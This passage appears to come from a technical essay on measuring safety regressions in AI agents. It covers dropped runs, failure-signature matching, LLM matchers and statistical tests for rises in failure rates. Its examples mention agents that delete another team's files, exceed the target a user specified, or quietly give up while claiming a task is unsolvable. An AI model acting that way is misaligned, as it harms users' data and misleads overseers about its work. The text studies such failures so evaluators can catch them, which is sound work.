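Suppose 100 of 1,000 runs would be unsafe if nothing interrupted them. The agent installs extra software in these runs, and half of them run out of memory and crash before the agent does any harm. Only 45 of the 900 safe runs crash. The team drops the 95 crashed runs and finds 50 unsafe runs among the other 905, so it reports an unsafe rate of 5.5% when the true rate is 10%.

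Replacing the dropped runs would not correct this. Unsafe replacement runs would crash just as often, so about 5.5% of the completed runs would still be unsafe. Choosing replacements in advance prevents the team from selecting results it likes, but the team would still see only the runs that didn't crash.

Dropped runs can also hide a safety regression. If the previous version had a rate of 6% with no dropped runs, the new version's 4.4% looks like an improvement. But if more than 20 of its 100 dropped runs would have been unsafe, its rate over all 1,000 runs would be above 6%.

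Infrastructure issues sometimes prevent a team from running every item in a benchmark. Epoch AI's *why benchmarking is hard* reports that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified for this reason when it evaluated o3 and o4-mini. The score on the full set could vary by up to 4.6 percentage points, depending on the results for the 23 missing problems. Rerunning the other 477 would not narrow that range, because the missing problems might be unusually easy or hard.

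In the example with 100 dropped runs, the team could narrow the range by checking when each run stopped. Suppose 80 of them stopped before the model received the task. The model could not have caused those failures, so the team can reasonably leave them out, provided they are not concentrated in a few items. The team then reads the other 20 transcripts and finds five in which the agent had already done something unsafe. Adding these to the 40 known model failures gives 45 and leaves 15 runs unresolved. The rate is now between 4.9% (45 ÷ 920) and 6.5% (60 ÷ 920).

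Others can work out such a range only if the team publishes how many runs it dropped. Liu recommends that leaderboards report the share of runs that the grader checked, and cites an audit of 50 code repositories, none of which reported failed or skipped runs.

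## Signatures of model behaviour

Harness errors are easy to match because a program prints nearly the same message each time, but a model writes new text in every run. In the build-cache item, an agent might delete another team's file with a shell command in one run and a short Python script in the next, and give a different reason each time. The deletion leaves no stack trace because the code runs without error. Exact text matching, as used at SAP, would rarely match two such failures.

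A signature for this failure therefore has to describe what the agent did, regardless of its wording. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) gives a small example program that uses a language model to sort transcripts by how the agent refused. One category is for agents that avoid a task without openly refusing, including those that give up and claim the task has no solution. A list of refusal phrases would miss many of these cases.

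An agent's choice of tools varies less than its wording. In *Automata from Agent Traces*, Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026) reduced each step in 12 public collections of transcripts to a label, such as the name of the tool, and needed only 6 to 42 labels per collection. They then mapped which label could follow which. On a customer-service test, a single map fitted the runs of four models.

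An agent's sequence of actions may reveal more about the task than about the failure. *Taxi* (Dar, 2026) compared four agents that had judged the same 2,737 warnings from a code security scanner. On a scale where 1 means an identical mix of actions, two models working on the same warning scored 0.58 on average, while one model working on two different warnings scored 0.29. Whether the two models reached the same verdict changed the score by only about 0.02. In one case, a Claude model and a DeepSeek model read the same three files in the same order, but one reported a vulnerability and the other dismissed the warning. Their actions would have given the same signature, although one of the verdicts must have been wrong.

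Action sequences still carry some information about failure. On their best dataset, Cho and colleagues ranked a failing run above a passing one 94% of the time. This helps predict whether a run will fail, but a team that wants to dismiss a failure needs to know why it happened.

### Combining the verdict with the behaviour

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Harness*, describe a method, released in June, by which a model improves its own harness. The system first sorts the model's failed runs by a signature with three parts:

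*φ* = (*c*, *q*, *m*)

Here *c* is what the grader finally rejected, such as a missing file. The second part, *q*, describes how the agent's behaviour contributed to that result, and *m* is the general mechanism, such as exploring for too long without writing any output. The system infers these from the transcript and groups two failures together only if all three parts match exactly.

The grader's verdict alone would not be enough to choose a fix, as two of their runs illustrate. In one, MiniMax M2.5 had to count the tokens in a dataset but kept exploring the data and never wrote the answer file. In the other, Qwen3.5 wrote the required script, ran into repeated errors while editing it, and deleted it. Both runs ended with a required file missing, but the first model needed an instruction to create its output early, and the second needed a reminder to restore missing files after an error.

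After grouping the failures, the model proposes small changes to the harness to address the most common failures. The system keeps a change only if more tasks pass in at least one of two task sets and no fewer pass in the other. Zhang and colleagues tried this with three models on three benchmarks, and the pass rate rose in all nine combinations. The largest gain was from 44.4% to 85.0%, for GLM-5 on a test of everyday applications, and the smallest was from 52.0% to 55.5%, for the same model on programming tasks.

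These gains suggest that the signatures were useful, but they do not measure how often the signatures were right. A wrong signature does little harm in this system, because a change based on it will probably fail the tests. But if a safety team dismissed a failure based on the same signature, nothing afterwards would expose the mistake.

### Grouping failures by cause

Exact agreement also requires the system to use the same label for the same mechanism every time. *ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of two labels that can describe the same failure, `inconsistent-timing-artifact` and `invalid-timing-artifact`. Their system compares the meaning of the explanations instead.

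1. A language model explains each failure. It notes what the agent did wrong or left out, at what stage, under what condition, and what it should have done.

2. An embedding model converts the explanation into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists. ProbeAgent subtracts the average list from each one, because all the texts describe failures of agents and would otherwise look too much alike. It then measures the similarity of two failures as the cosine of the angle between their lists, which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction.

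3. The system links pairs with a high similarity and rejects pairs with a low one. For close neighbours in between, a language model decides whether the two failures have the same mechanism.

4. Links can form chains in which the first failure resembles the second and the second resembles the third, but the first and third have little in common. ProbeAgent therefore splits a group unless the average similarity within it exceeds the highest similarity between any member and any outsider by at least 0.02.

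5. A language model writes a description of each group. ProbeAgent accepts it only if it fits every failure in the group and none of the 15 most similar failures outside.

The explanation in the first step keeps the system from sorting failures by topic. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *PROBELLM*, which describes an earlier system, that embeddings of the prompts alone tend to group failures by topic and mix up different kinds of error. When the researchers removed the group check in the fourth step in a test on 961 failures, 650 of them merged into one group.

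Huang and colleagues applied ProbeAgent to 22 combinations of model and harness, on tasks from ten benchmarks. It collected 1,244 failures in 565 groups and produced an acceptable description for 536 of the groups. One description covers agents that planned the necessary action but never carried it out. Another covers agents that transferred a customer to a human and then skipped the steps needed to close the case.

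To check the descriptions, two people each read 30 failures. They saw each failure once with the description of its own group and once with a description from the most similar other group. Even though they could read the whole transcript, on average they accepted 90.0% of the correct descriptions and rejected 83.3% of the wrong ones. These comparisons were deliberately difficult, but a new kind of failure that resembles an old one would present the same difficulty.

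The groups also suggest how much work matching could save. Suppose the 1,244 failures had arrived one at a time and the store had started empty. The first failure in each of the 565 groups would have had nothing to match, so even a perfect matcher would have recognised only 679 failures, or 55%. At SAP, exact matching recognised 76% of the flaky failures. The comparison is rough, because ProbeAgent's failures came from many agents and from tasks it had partly designed to make earlier failures recur.

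To test an explanation of a failure, ProbeAgent built new tasks that kept the suspected condition and changed everything else, such as the subject or the file format. If an agent had analysed a spreadsheet without saving the result, the new task might ask it to query a database and save the result. Of the 94 explanations tested on at least three new tasks, 48 described an error that never recurred, and only 20 described one that recurred in at least two thirds of the tasks. Some of the 48 may have been wrong, while others may have described an error that the agent makes only occasionally. In either case, a plausible explanation of one transcript is weak grounds for a permanent entry in a signature store.

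### Faults that show up across many runs

The Taxi system, which Dar released in November, groups the individual steps of a run instead of whole failures. It embeds each step once and then uses *k*-means, a standard method that divides the steps into *k* clusters, assigning each step to the cluster with the nearest centre. A language model reads a small sample from each cluster and names the cluster. The method takes little compute because no language model has to read every transcript. Dar's comparison of the four agents covered 10,515 runs and 87,140 steps.

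One cluster of searches that had returned nothing exposed a fault that nobody had noticed. In many of them, the agent had searched with a valid pattern, but a tool further down the line could not handle patterns and reported that there were no matches. The agents tried something else and often finished the task, so no single run looked wrong and the final results gave no hint of a problem. The fault became visible only because there were so many nearly identical steps. Similarly, a cluster of login failures led to a single revoked access token.

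In both cases the benefit came from investigating a familiar pattern. A team that had stored "search returned nothing" as a known failure signature and dismissed every match would have missed the broken tool.

Shared failures can also point to a fault in the benchmark. All four agents in Dar's comparison were marked wrong on 574 warnings, compared with about 120 expected if their errors had been independent. Nearly half of the 574 came from a single code repository. The benchmark labels 5% of that repository's warnings as genuine, while the agents judged 58% to be genuine, and the code they cited does look exploitable. Dar suggests that the labels may be wrong, in which case a team that counted these verdicts as model failures would have mistaken labelling errors for agent errors.

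### What a match establishes

An accurate match shows that a failure is of a known kind, but how informative this is depends on how broad the kind is. When Huang and colleagues sorted 961 failures into eight conventional categories, 264 fell under "incomplete work". ProbeAgent divided the same 264 among 163 groups. Each of these failures would match hundreds of others in the broad category, while many would match nothing in the narrow groups. The researchers controlled how fine the groups were by adjusting the margin in the fourth step, and no setting is correct for every purpose.

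Even a precise match does not show that the failure is harmless. In another of Dar's examples, a cluster contained steps in which an agent had investigated beyond the target the user had specified, yet the runs still counted as successful. This signature would be familiar to a safety team only because the agent had exceeded its instructions many times.

A match also doesn't show whether the failure has become more frequent, because frequency can't be measured from a single transcript. Methods such as the "behavioural fingerprints" in *AgentAssay* (2026) therefore compare many runs of each version.

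Two transcripts can also share a signature and have different causes. Suppose a team uses three-part signatures for the build-cache item. An agent running the old version of a model looks up who owns the largest file, but the lookup tool has lost its connection and returns an empty list. The agent concludes that nobody owns the file and deletes it. When the team repairs the tool and reruns the item, the agent leaves the file alone, so the team stores the signature as a false alarm. Later, an agent running a new version deletes the file without looking up the owner, and its transcript has the same signature.

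| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| What the grader rejected | Another team's file is missing | Another team's file is missing |
| The agent's part in it | Its command deleted the file | Its command deleted the file |
| Mechanism | Did not establish who owned the file | Did not establish who owned the file |
| Detail outside the signature | The lookup tool returned an empty list | The agent never used the lookup tool |

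The first three rows are identical, so the team dismisses the second failure. But repairing the tool did not prevent that failure, and the new version may delete users' files in the same way.

Adding the tool's response to the signature would separate the two cases, but the team would have to know beforehand which details matter. The old version's failure arguably did not belong in the store either, because a more careful agent would have asked when it got an empty list, and users' tools also break.

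### Language models as matchers

Since the wording varies, most of these systems use a language model to decide whether two failures are alike. That model can be very good at recognising a failure but poor at classifying it. Beesetty (2026), in *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*, had Claude Sonnet 5 examine right and wrong answers to mathematics problems in 11 languages. The model had to decide whether each answer was wrong and whether the cause was that the solver had noticed an important detail and then dropped or misused it. Native speakers judged a sample of the same answers.

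Beesetty measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The model and the native speakers had a kappa of 0.93 on whether the answer was correct, but 0.09 on the type of error. A second group of native speakers had a kappa of 0.66 with the first on the type of error, so the category was reasonably clear to people.

Most of the problem lay in the instructions. When Beesetty gave the model the same instructions as the native speakers, its agreement with the second group rose to 0.64. It also answered "unclear" more freely, which the original instructions had not allowed. A team could therefore improve its matcher a good deal by rewording the prompt, but it would need human labels to find out that the prompt needed rewording.

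The order of the tests also affected the results. Half of the failures showed evidence of more than one type of error, and the program assigned each to the first type that fitted. Reversing two of the tests changed the most common type for 11 of the 12 models in the study. A signature store would have the same weakness. If the matcher compares a failure with known false alarms first, it will dismiss an ambiguous case that it would have kept if it had checked known model failures first.

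Some of the errors the matcher attributed to the models were faults in the test. One problem described puppies with spots, but the Bengali and Chinese translations left out the spots, which changed the correct answer from 89% to 11%. The models solved the problem as translated. The matcher still flagged 27 of the 32 transcripts in these two languages as cases where the model had noticed a detail and dropped it. The two groups of native speakers found this in only four and eight transcripts.

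Other studies report disagreement between matchers. In *Silent Failures in Quantized LLM Reasoning* (2026), two language models gave the same label to 71.3% of 600 outputs. They agreed on 90.3% of the outputs with no failure but never on "confidence snowballing", in which one early error carries through to the end. In *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026), a language model and a set of text patterns each tagged the same failures. On average, only about a third of the tags assigned by either method were assigned by both.

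Taking a vote among several models helps less than it might seem, because they tend to make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten model judges. The usual formula for *n* equally correlated judges gives

effective number of judges = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × correlation) = 10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5

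which agrees with their estimate. Ten votes for dismissing a failure would therefore be worth about as much as three or four independent ones.

Matching works much better when there is something concrete to compare. *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026) describes a language model that decided whether a reported fault in a program was the same as a known vulnerability. It agreed with two security researchers on 48 of 50 reports and wrongly rejected a match in the other two. The researchers also checked every match the model accepted in the whole evaluation and found one mistake. Signatures of model behaviour would probably be more reliable if they recorded specific events, such as the empty list from the lookup tool, as well as a general account of the agent's error.

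### Does the store survive a new version?

The fourth premise of the argument for matching is that the store of failure signatures stays valid when the model version changes. If a new version words an old failure differently, the matcher may miss it, and the team will do an unnecessary rerun. The team may also wrongly dismiss a new kind of failure because it resembles an old one.

Some evidence suggests that failures carry over between models. *Inference-Time Weak-to-Strong Generalization from Small Language Model Failure Modes* (2026) ranked types of reasoning error by how common they were in small and large models. The rankings were very similar within the Qwen and Llama families, with correlations of 0.91 and 0.88 (1 means the same order), but the correlations between families were much weaker. *FailureScope* (2026) predicted the failures of each of 17 models from those of the others.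 One of its methods worked almost perfectly for some models but no better than chance for Yi-34B, an older model that, like a newly trained version, had little benchmark data.

Even when rankings are similar, a particular failure may no longer have the same cause. *Beyond End-to-End Success* (2026) tested this with a task in which an agent had to find a value in a simulated network and later use it. Gemini 2.5 Flash often failed to find the value, but completed the task 97.6% of the time when it found it. Gemini 3.7 Flash nearly always found the value, at least without the researchers' help, but completed the task only 36.1% of the time when it found it.

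The help was a hint about how to reach the different parts of the network. The older model found the value in 65.5% of runs when it received an irrelevant message and in 95.4% when it received the hint. For the newer model, the hint reduced the figure from 98.9% to 79.1%. Both experiments used the same task and harness. A signature based on the final result would have matched the two models' failures, even though the failures occurred at different stages and the hint had opposite effects on how often they occurred.

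ProbeAgent's more specific groups seldom carried over from one agent to another. Among three variants of GPT-5.6 tested with the same harness and starting tasks, one pair shared one group, another shared two, and the third shared none. Changing only the harness around Claude Sonnet 5 gave similar results, with four of six pairs sharing no groups. ProbeAgent adapts its tasks during testing, so the overlap might have been larger if every agent had faced identical tasks. Still, a store of such specific signatures might need rebuilding for each version, which would cancel much of the saving.

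Old signatures can also fall out of use. In *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (2026), 12 of 28 types of failure had stopped occurring by the 92nd round of improvements to a system. An unused signature does no harm until a new failure happens to resemble it, and by then the team may have forgotten the original problem.

A system's matching method determines whether it can recognise a new failure as new. With *k*-means, Taxi assigns every new step to the nearest existing cluster, however far away it is. Dar warns that old categories can distort the view of new data. Taxi's other methods can leave a step unmatched. The step may fit none of the text patterns, or a language model choosing among written definitions can answer "none of these".

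*Failure-Guided Co-Evolution of Prompts and Training Data* (2026) describes a procedure close to what a safety team would need. A language model compares each new failure with the stored description of every existing group and creates a new group if none fits. But it may also rewrite a description to make later matching easier. If it broadens the description of a known false alarm, failures that nobody has investigated will begin to match it and be dismissed.

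To find failures that no stored signature covers, a team could use a tool such as *Hodoscope* (2026), which looks for behaviours that distinguish one group of agents from another without relying on a list of categories. The team could use it to compare the old and new versions before checking the stored signatures.

Taxi also lets each automated check list past runs that are known failures. Before Taxi reports a result, it confirms that the check still flags those runs, and reports an error in the check if it doesn't. A signature store could use the same safeguard. A team could keep the original transcripts with each signature and repeat the matching whenever it changed the prompt or the matching model, to see whether the matcher still recognises the old failures. Somebody would still have to read a sample of the matching failures from a new version, because this test could not show that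 they have the same cause as the old ones.

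## Detecting a change in the failure rate

A match shows that a team has seen a kind of failure before. To find out whether a new version of the model fails in that way more often, the team has to count the occurrences in the runs of both versions and compare the counts.

In statistical terms, a safety regression is a difference between two probabilities. Let *p*₁ be the failure rate of the old version and *p*₂ that of the new one, on the same items and with the same harness, grader and temperature. The new version has regressed if

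*p*₂ − *p*₁ > *δ*

where *δ* is the smallest rise that matters to the team. *AgentAssay* uses the same definition, but with pass rates. The team cannot observe either probability. It has only the counts, which vary between batches of runs, so it has to work out whether sampling noise could plausibly have produced the difference.

The rates can describe a single item, a group of related items or a whole evaluation. In *CASPER*, Muse, Briand and colleagues (2026) argue for using groups, because a failure on one item is weak evidence of a general problem and a change in the overall score does not show which behaviour got worse. Their system groups related items and predicts which groups an update has damaged, so that developers can test those first. A team can also group failures by signature and keep a separate rate for each one.

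### Five matches in 200 runs

Suppose the signature for deleting another team's file appeared 12 times in 2,000 runs of the old version (0.6%) and then five times in 200 runs of the new version (2.5%). A rule like SAP's would dismiss all five, because the 12 earlier matches exceed even the strictest threshold An and colleagues tried.

At the old rate, 200 runs would contain 1.2 of these failures on average. If the runs are independent, the probability of exactly *k* occurrences in *n* runs is

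(number of ways to choose *k* runs from *n*) × *p*ᵏ × (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

| Occurrences in 200 runs | Probability if the rate is still 0.6% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30.0% |
| 1 | 36.2% |
| 2 | 21.8% |
| 3 | 8.7% |
| 4 | 2.6% |
| 5 or more | 0.8% |

Five or more occurrences would therefore have a probability of only about 0.008. But this calculation treats the 0.6% rate as exact. That rate is an estimate from only 12 failures, and the true rate could easily be anywhere from 0.3% to 1.0%.

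Fisher's exact test allows for that uncertainty. It takes the 17 occurrences in all 2,200 runs and calculates the probability that five or more would fall among the 200 new runs by chance if the version made no difference. That probability is about 0.015, or 1 in 68. It is not the probability that the model is unchanged, which also depends on how likely a change was before the test. The result is still good reason to investigate failures that matching would have discarded.

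The size of the rise is much less certain. Five failures in 200 runs are compatible with any rate from 0.8% to 5.7%, so the new version might delete files slightly more often than the old one or nearly ten times as often.

SAP's signature store could not support this test, because it mostly stops counting once a signature reaches the threshold and does not record how many runs produced the count. A store for safety evaluations would have to count every occurrence, including the matched ones, and record how many times each version attempted each item. The team would also have to use the same matcher for both versions, because a looser matcher would find more occurrences even if the model had not changed. Dropped runs can also bias the rates if unsafe runs are more likely to crash.

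### Searching through many signatures

A store may hold dozens of signatures, and a team that tests all of them may find an apparent rise by chance. If the team tests 50 independent signatures, each with a 1.5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 53%. If the team noticed the file deletions only because their increase was the most striking of the 50, the figure of 0.015 overstates the evidence.

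The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. For 50 signatures and an overall limit of 5%, the probability for each signature must be 0.001 or lower. The file-deletion signature would then need seven occurrences in 200 runs instead of five. *Mind the GAP* (2026), a safety study of agents that use tools, applied this correction to 18 planned comparisons and required a probability below about 0.0028 for each.

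*AgentAssay* uses a slightly less strict version called Holm–Bonferroni. It compares the smallest of the 50 probabilities with 0.05 ÷ 50, the next smallest with 0.05 ÷ 49, and so on, stopping at the first probability that is above its threshold.

Either correction makes real regressions easier to miss. If the true rate of file deletion had risen to 2.5%, the new version would produce at least five occurrences in 56% of 200-run tests, but at least seven in only 24%.

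If a signature looks suspicious, it may be better to run the new version again and count only that signature. Suppose the team adds 400 runs and decides beforehand to report a regression if the signature appears at least seven times. The team would report a regression about 1% of the time if the signature's rate is still 0.6%, and 87% of the time if it has risen to 2.5%. The team doesn't need to correct for the other 49 signatures, because it chose this one before seeing the new data. It has to leave the original five failures out of the second test, because they are the reason it chose the signature.

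### How many runs a comparison needs

The usual approximation for the number of runs of each version is

*n* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

Here *z*₁ is 1.96 for a two-sided test at the 5% level, which has a 2.5% chance of falsely reporting a rise and the same chance of falsely reporting a fall. The value of *z*₂ is 0.84, which gives the test an 80% chance (its power) of detecting a real change of this size.

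| Old rate | New rate | Runs needed per version |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 200 |
| 1% | 5% | 280 |
| 1% | 2% | 2,300 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 23,500 |

A doubling of a rare failure's rate is therefore much harder to detect than a doubling of a common one's. Improvements can be even harder to detect. Kaur (2026) calculates in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that showing a fall from 1% to 0.5% takes 4,670 prompts per version. With AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, even a one-sided test for improvement would detect that fall only 22.6% of the time.

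Studies of agents often have fewer runs, because each one costs more. *Mind the GAP* had about 252 runs for each combination of model and instructions, which was enough to detect differences of 10 to 13 percentage points but almost certainly not a rise from 1% to 2%.

Small evaluations can also miss a real rise in the failure rate, so finding no significant rise doesn't show that the rate is unchanged. To claim that safety has not changed, a team has to show that any difference is smaller than a stated limit. *Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero* (2026) took this approach with a technique that speeds up a model by letting a smaller one draft its answers. Alongside the usual test for a difference, it tested whether the safety scores with and without the technique were within three percentage points of each other.

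Stored results can save many of these runs. Half the runs in an ordinary comparison go to measuring the old version, and a team with a long record of that version already has those results. The table shows how many new runs are needed to detect a rise from 1% to 2%, with the same 5% significance level and 80% power.

| Stored runs of the old version | Runs needed of the new version |
|---|---|
| 2,000 | 2,900 |
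| 5,000 | 1,350 |
| 10,000 | 1,140 |
| So many that the old rate is almost exact | 980 |

A team with 10,000 stored runs could avoid rerunning the old version and do about half as many runs of the new one. With only 2,000 stored runs, it would still avoid rerunning the old version but would need more runs of the new one to compensate.

Using stored results as the baseline is legitimate because they serve only to measure the old version, whereas matching uses them to decide what a failure of the new version means. *AgentAssay* also allows a team to reuse stored runs as the baseline, but the team needs fresh runs of the new version to detect a regression.

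The old runs have to be comparable to the new ones. If the team has since changed the harness, rewritten some items or replaced the grader, a difference between the rates may have nothing to do with the model.

Users' conversations can provide a much longer record of rare behaviour than any evaluation. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases of GPT-5-series models, and compared forecasts of misbehaviour with the rates later observed. It excluded conversations with attachments and those from users who had not allowed this use of their data. A team with such a baseline would need to test the new version on similar conversations, because failure rates on ordinary requests are not comparable with those on prompts designed to provoke misbehaviour.

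### When the new version never fails

If a failure is never observed, its estimated rate is zero, but its true rate may be higher. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) traces this warning to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand about medical complications not yet seen in a group of patients.

At a failure rate of *p*, the probability of *n* clean runs in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that would still produce such a result 5% of the time is

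*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

By the rule of three, a team that sees no failures in 300 runs can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. For no failures on AdvBench's 520 prompts, Kaur gives the exact limit as 0.57%.

Even if the file-deletion signature had not appeared in the 200 runs of the new version, the team could not have concluded that the developers had fixed the problem. The signature's rate could still have been as high as 1.5%, more than twice the old rate, and a version that failed at the old rate would produce no deletions in 30% of such tests.

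A single failure can be evidence for either a higher or a lower failure rate. Kaur compares the probability of a result under one failure rate with its probability under a rate half as high. If the two rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, one failure in 520 runs is 1.5 times as likely under the higher rate. If they are 1% and 0.5%, the same result is almost seven times as likely under the lower rate, since a model with a 1% failure rate would be expected to fail about five times. In both cases, a team that dismisses the failure as noise loses information.

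The rule of three also applies to failures that match nothing in the store. If 600 runs of a new version produce no unfamiliar signature, the chance that the next run will produce one is probably below 0.5%. Once unfamiliar failures appear, the team needs another method, such as the Good–Turing estimate, which divides the number of signatures seen exactly once by the number of runs. If nine signatures have each appeared once in 2,000 runs, the estimated chance that the next run will produce a new one is 9 ÷ 2,000, or 0.45%.

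*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) develops an upper limit for the same probability that stays valid however often the team checks it. With an ordinary limit, a team that recalculates after every run and stops when the number looks good will sometimes stop on a lucky streak. On records of real coding agents, the new limit was lower than a Good–Turing limit corrected for repeated checks, and lower even than an uncorrected one that allows for only a single check.

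The guarantee holds only if the test tasks resemble what users will ask for, or if the team knows how they differ. It also covers only one version of a model. After an update, the team would have to start again with new runs, although it could still treat failures in the old store as familiar.

### More runs or more items

All the calculations so far assume that runs are independent and draw on the same mixture of items. If either assumption is wrong, the same totals can support opposite conclusions.

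Suppose the 2,000 runs of the old version were 20 runs of each of 100 items, and all 12 file deletions happened on one item. The old version's failure rate on that item was 60%. To save money, the team tests the new version on only ten of the items, again with 20 runs each, and the five deletions all happen on that same item. The overall rate has risen from 0.6% to 2.5%, but the rate on that item has fallen from 60% to 25%.

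Suppose the team instead runs all 100 items twice. The troublesome item can account for at most two of the five deletions. At least three must have come from the other items, which showed no deletions in 1,980 runs of the old version. That would be much stronger evidence of a regression than the totals alone.

Repeated runs of one item show how the model behaves on that item, but they say little about the others. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured what this means for a test score. They gave 16 models 99 recent programming problems from the website LeetCode, with two versions of the instructions and five runs of each, for a total of 15,840 runs. In their notation, the formula that Mustahsan and colleagues used for the variance of an average score, with *N* problems and *R* runs of each, is

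(1 ÷ *N*) × (*σ*²_b + *μ*_w ÷ *R*)

where *σ*²_b is the variance of the success rate between problems and *μ*_w is the average variance between runs of the same problem. Even infinitely many runs would remove only the second term, so the variance can fall by no more than a factor of

1 + *μ*_w ÷ *σ*²_b

Zhou and colleagues call this the variance ceiling. Its median across models was 1.34, and it ranged from 1.05 to 1.71. The width of a confidence interval depends on the square root of the variance, so even unlimited runs would narrow the interval by only about 14% for the median model and 23% at most. On average, a model had the same result in all five runs on 80% of the problems, so there was little variation for further runs to average out.

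Treating the five runs of each problem as independent makes the interval about half as wide as it should be for estimating how well a model would do on new problems, and about twice as wide as it should be for estimating how well it does on these 99 problems. NIST, the US standards agency, also distinguishes in its guidance between accuracy on a fixed benchmark and accuracy on the wider set of questions that the benchmark represents.

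A team checking for a safety regression may want to know whether the failure rate changed on the evaluation's items and whether it changed on prompts outside the evaluation. Running both versions of the model on the same items removes the effect of differences in item difficulty, and extra runs then make the estimate for those items more precise. But an update may affect some items more than others, so a conclusion about prompts outside the evaluation still requires more items.

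New items have to be written and checked, which can cost far more than a run. Zhou and colleagues derived the number of runs per problem that gives the most precise score for a fixed budget:

*R* = √[(*μ*_w ÷ *σ*²_b) × (cost of a new problem ÷ cost of a run)]

With typical variances, a problem that costs as much as 100 runs should get about five runs. The recommended starting point is two or three runs per problem, which is enough to estimate the two variances and decide whether more are worthwhile.

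The LeetCode study used one benchmark at a temperature of 0.3, and the ceiling would be higher for tasks on which a model often both passes and fails. Bjarnason and colleagues' 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified seem to include a larger share of such tasks. With one combination of model and harness, the agent solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt. Over five attempts, it solved 52.9% at least once but only 15.5% every time, so about 37% of tasks had mixed results, compared with 20% in the LeetCode study.

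Bjarnason and colleagues describe two runs of the same task at temperature 0 that were identical for 93 tokens, until one continued "Let me search" and the other "Let me check". The first agent looked in a single file, put its fix in the wrong place and failed the task. The second searched the whole directory and solved it.

Single-pass scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, so comparing two agents can take many passes through the 500 tasks. With typical variation, detecting a 2-point difference takes nine passes per agent. Detecting a 1-point difference takes 36 passes, or 18,000 attempts, per agent, and the result still applies only to these 500 tasks.

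Different items can also be less independent than they look. Benchmark authors often write many prompts from one template, and a model that fails on one is more likely to fail on the others. The standard correction divides the number of prompts by

1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

where *m* is the number of prompts per template and *ρ* is the correlation between their results. Kaur shows that even a correlation of 0.1, with ten prompts per template, gives a divisor of 1.9. A set of 520 prompts would then provide about as much information as 274 independent ones.

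Published reports do not always include the data needed to allow for this. Kaur cites the Claude 2 report, in which four of 328 prompts produced a harmful answer. Anthropic sampled five answers per prompt but did not report how many of the 1,640 answers were harmful, so the rate per answer, which is what users would experience, is unknown.

### Changes in single items

An evaluation's overall failure rate can stay the same while some items get safer and others get worse. Researchers use the term "negative flip" for a case where a newer model gets something wrong that its predecessor got right. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) gives an example from an update of Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3. When asked for the loudest animal on Earth, Qwen 2.5 gave the expected answer, the blue whale, but Qwen 3 chose the howler monkey.

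If each version has answered each item once, a team can use McNemar's test, which ignores the items on which the two versions agree. Suppose nine items went from safe to unsafe and one went the other way. If the update had made no overall difference, each change would be equally likely in either direction, and a split at least as uneven as nine to one would occur about 2% of the time. The test can show that changes for the worse outnumber changes for the better, but it cannot identify which of the nine were due to random sampling.

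Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, tried to do this with a method from clinical psychology. Therapists use the Reliable Change Index to judge whether a patient's score has changed by more than the imprecision of the questionnaire would explain. In a study from April, Cacioli treated each test question as a patient and repeated answers as repeated measurements. For question *i*, the index is

(new success rate on *i* − old success rate on *i*) ÷ *S*

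where *S* is the standard error of the difference. A value above 1.96 counts as a reliable improvement and one below −1.96 as a reliable deterioration. To estimate *S*, Cacioli repeatedly split each model's answers into two random halves and measured how well the halves agreed.

The study used 2,000 multiple-choice questions on physics, law, psychology and economics, and each model answered every question ten times. Accuracy rose from 44.9% with Qwen 2.5 to 47.7% with Qwen 3. Cacioli excluded 1,348 questions that both models always got right or always got wrong. Of the remaining 652, the index classed 306 as improved and 254 as deteriorated. Qwen 3 did better in three subjects but worse in law, which the average alone doesn't show.

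The index reports changes on individual questions too readily because it uses the same *S* for all of them, even though results vary much more on a question that a model gets right half the time than on one it nearly always gets right. For the Qwen models *S* was 0.055, so a difference of two correct answers out of ten counted as reliable. If both versions had a true success rate of 50%, their totals would differ by two or more in about half of all comparisons. Fisher's exact test is much stricter with ten answers from each version. If one version got none right, the other would need at least five correct answers for the difference to count as reliable.

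However, noise cannot explain most of the changes in the Qwen pair, because the median difference among the questions classed as changed was nine answers out of ten. The total of 254 deteriorations was not unusually high, since the 95th percentile was 299 when Cacioli shuffled the version labels at random. The paper gives inconsistent figures for the other pair, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, with 591 changed questions in one place and 426 in another.

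Cacioli also compared the index with the common practice of taking one answer from each version at temperature 0. For the Llama pair, single answers missed 42% of the changes the index found, and a quarter of the changes they showed were not reliable according to the index. Some of the missed changes may have been noise that the index misclassified as change.

Ten runs per item are far too few for rare safety failures. Most items in a safety evaluation would probably pass all ten runs with both versions, so the index would exclude them. Yet an item that passes all ten runs could still have a failure rate of up to 26%.

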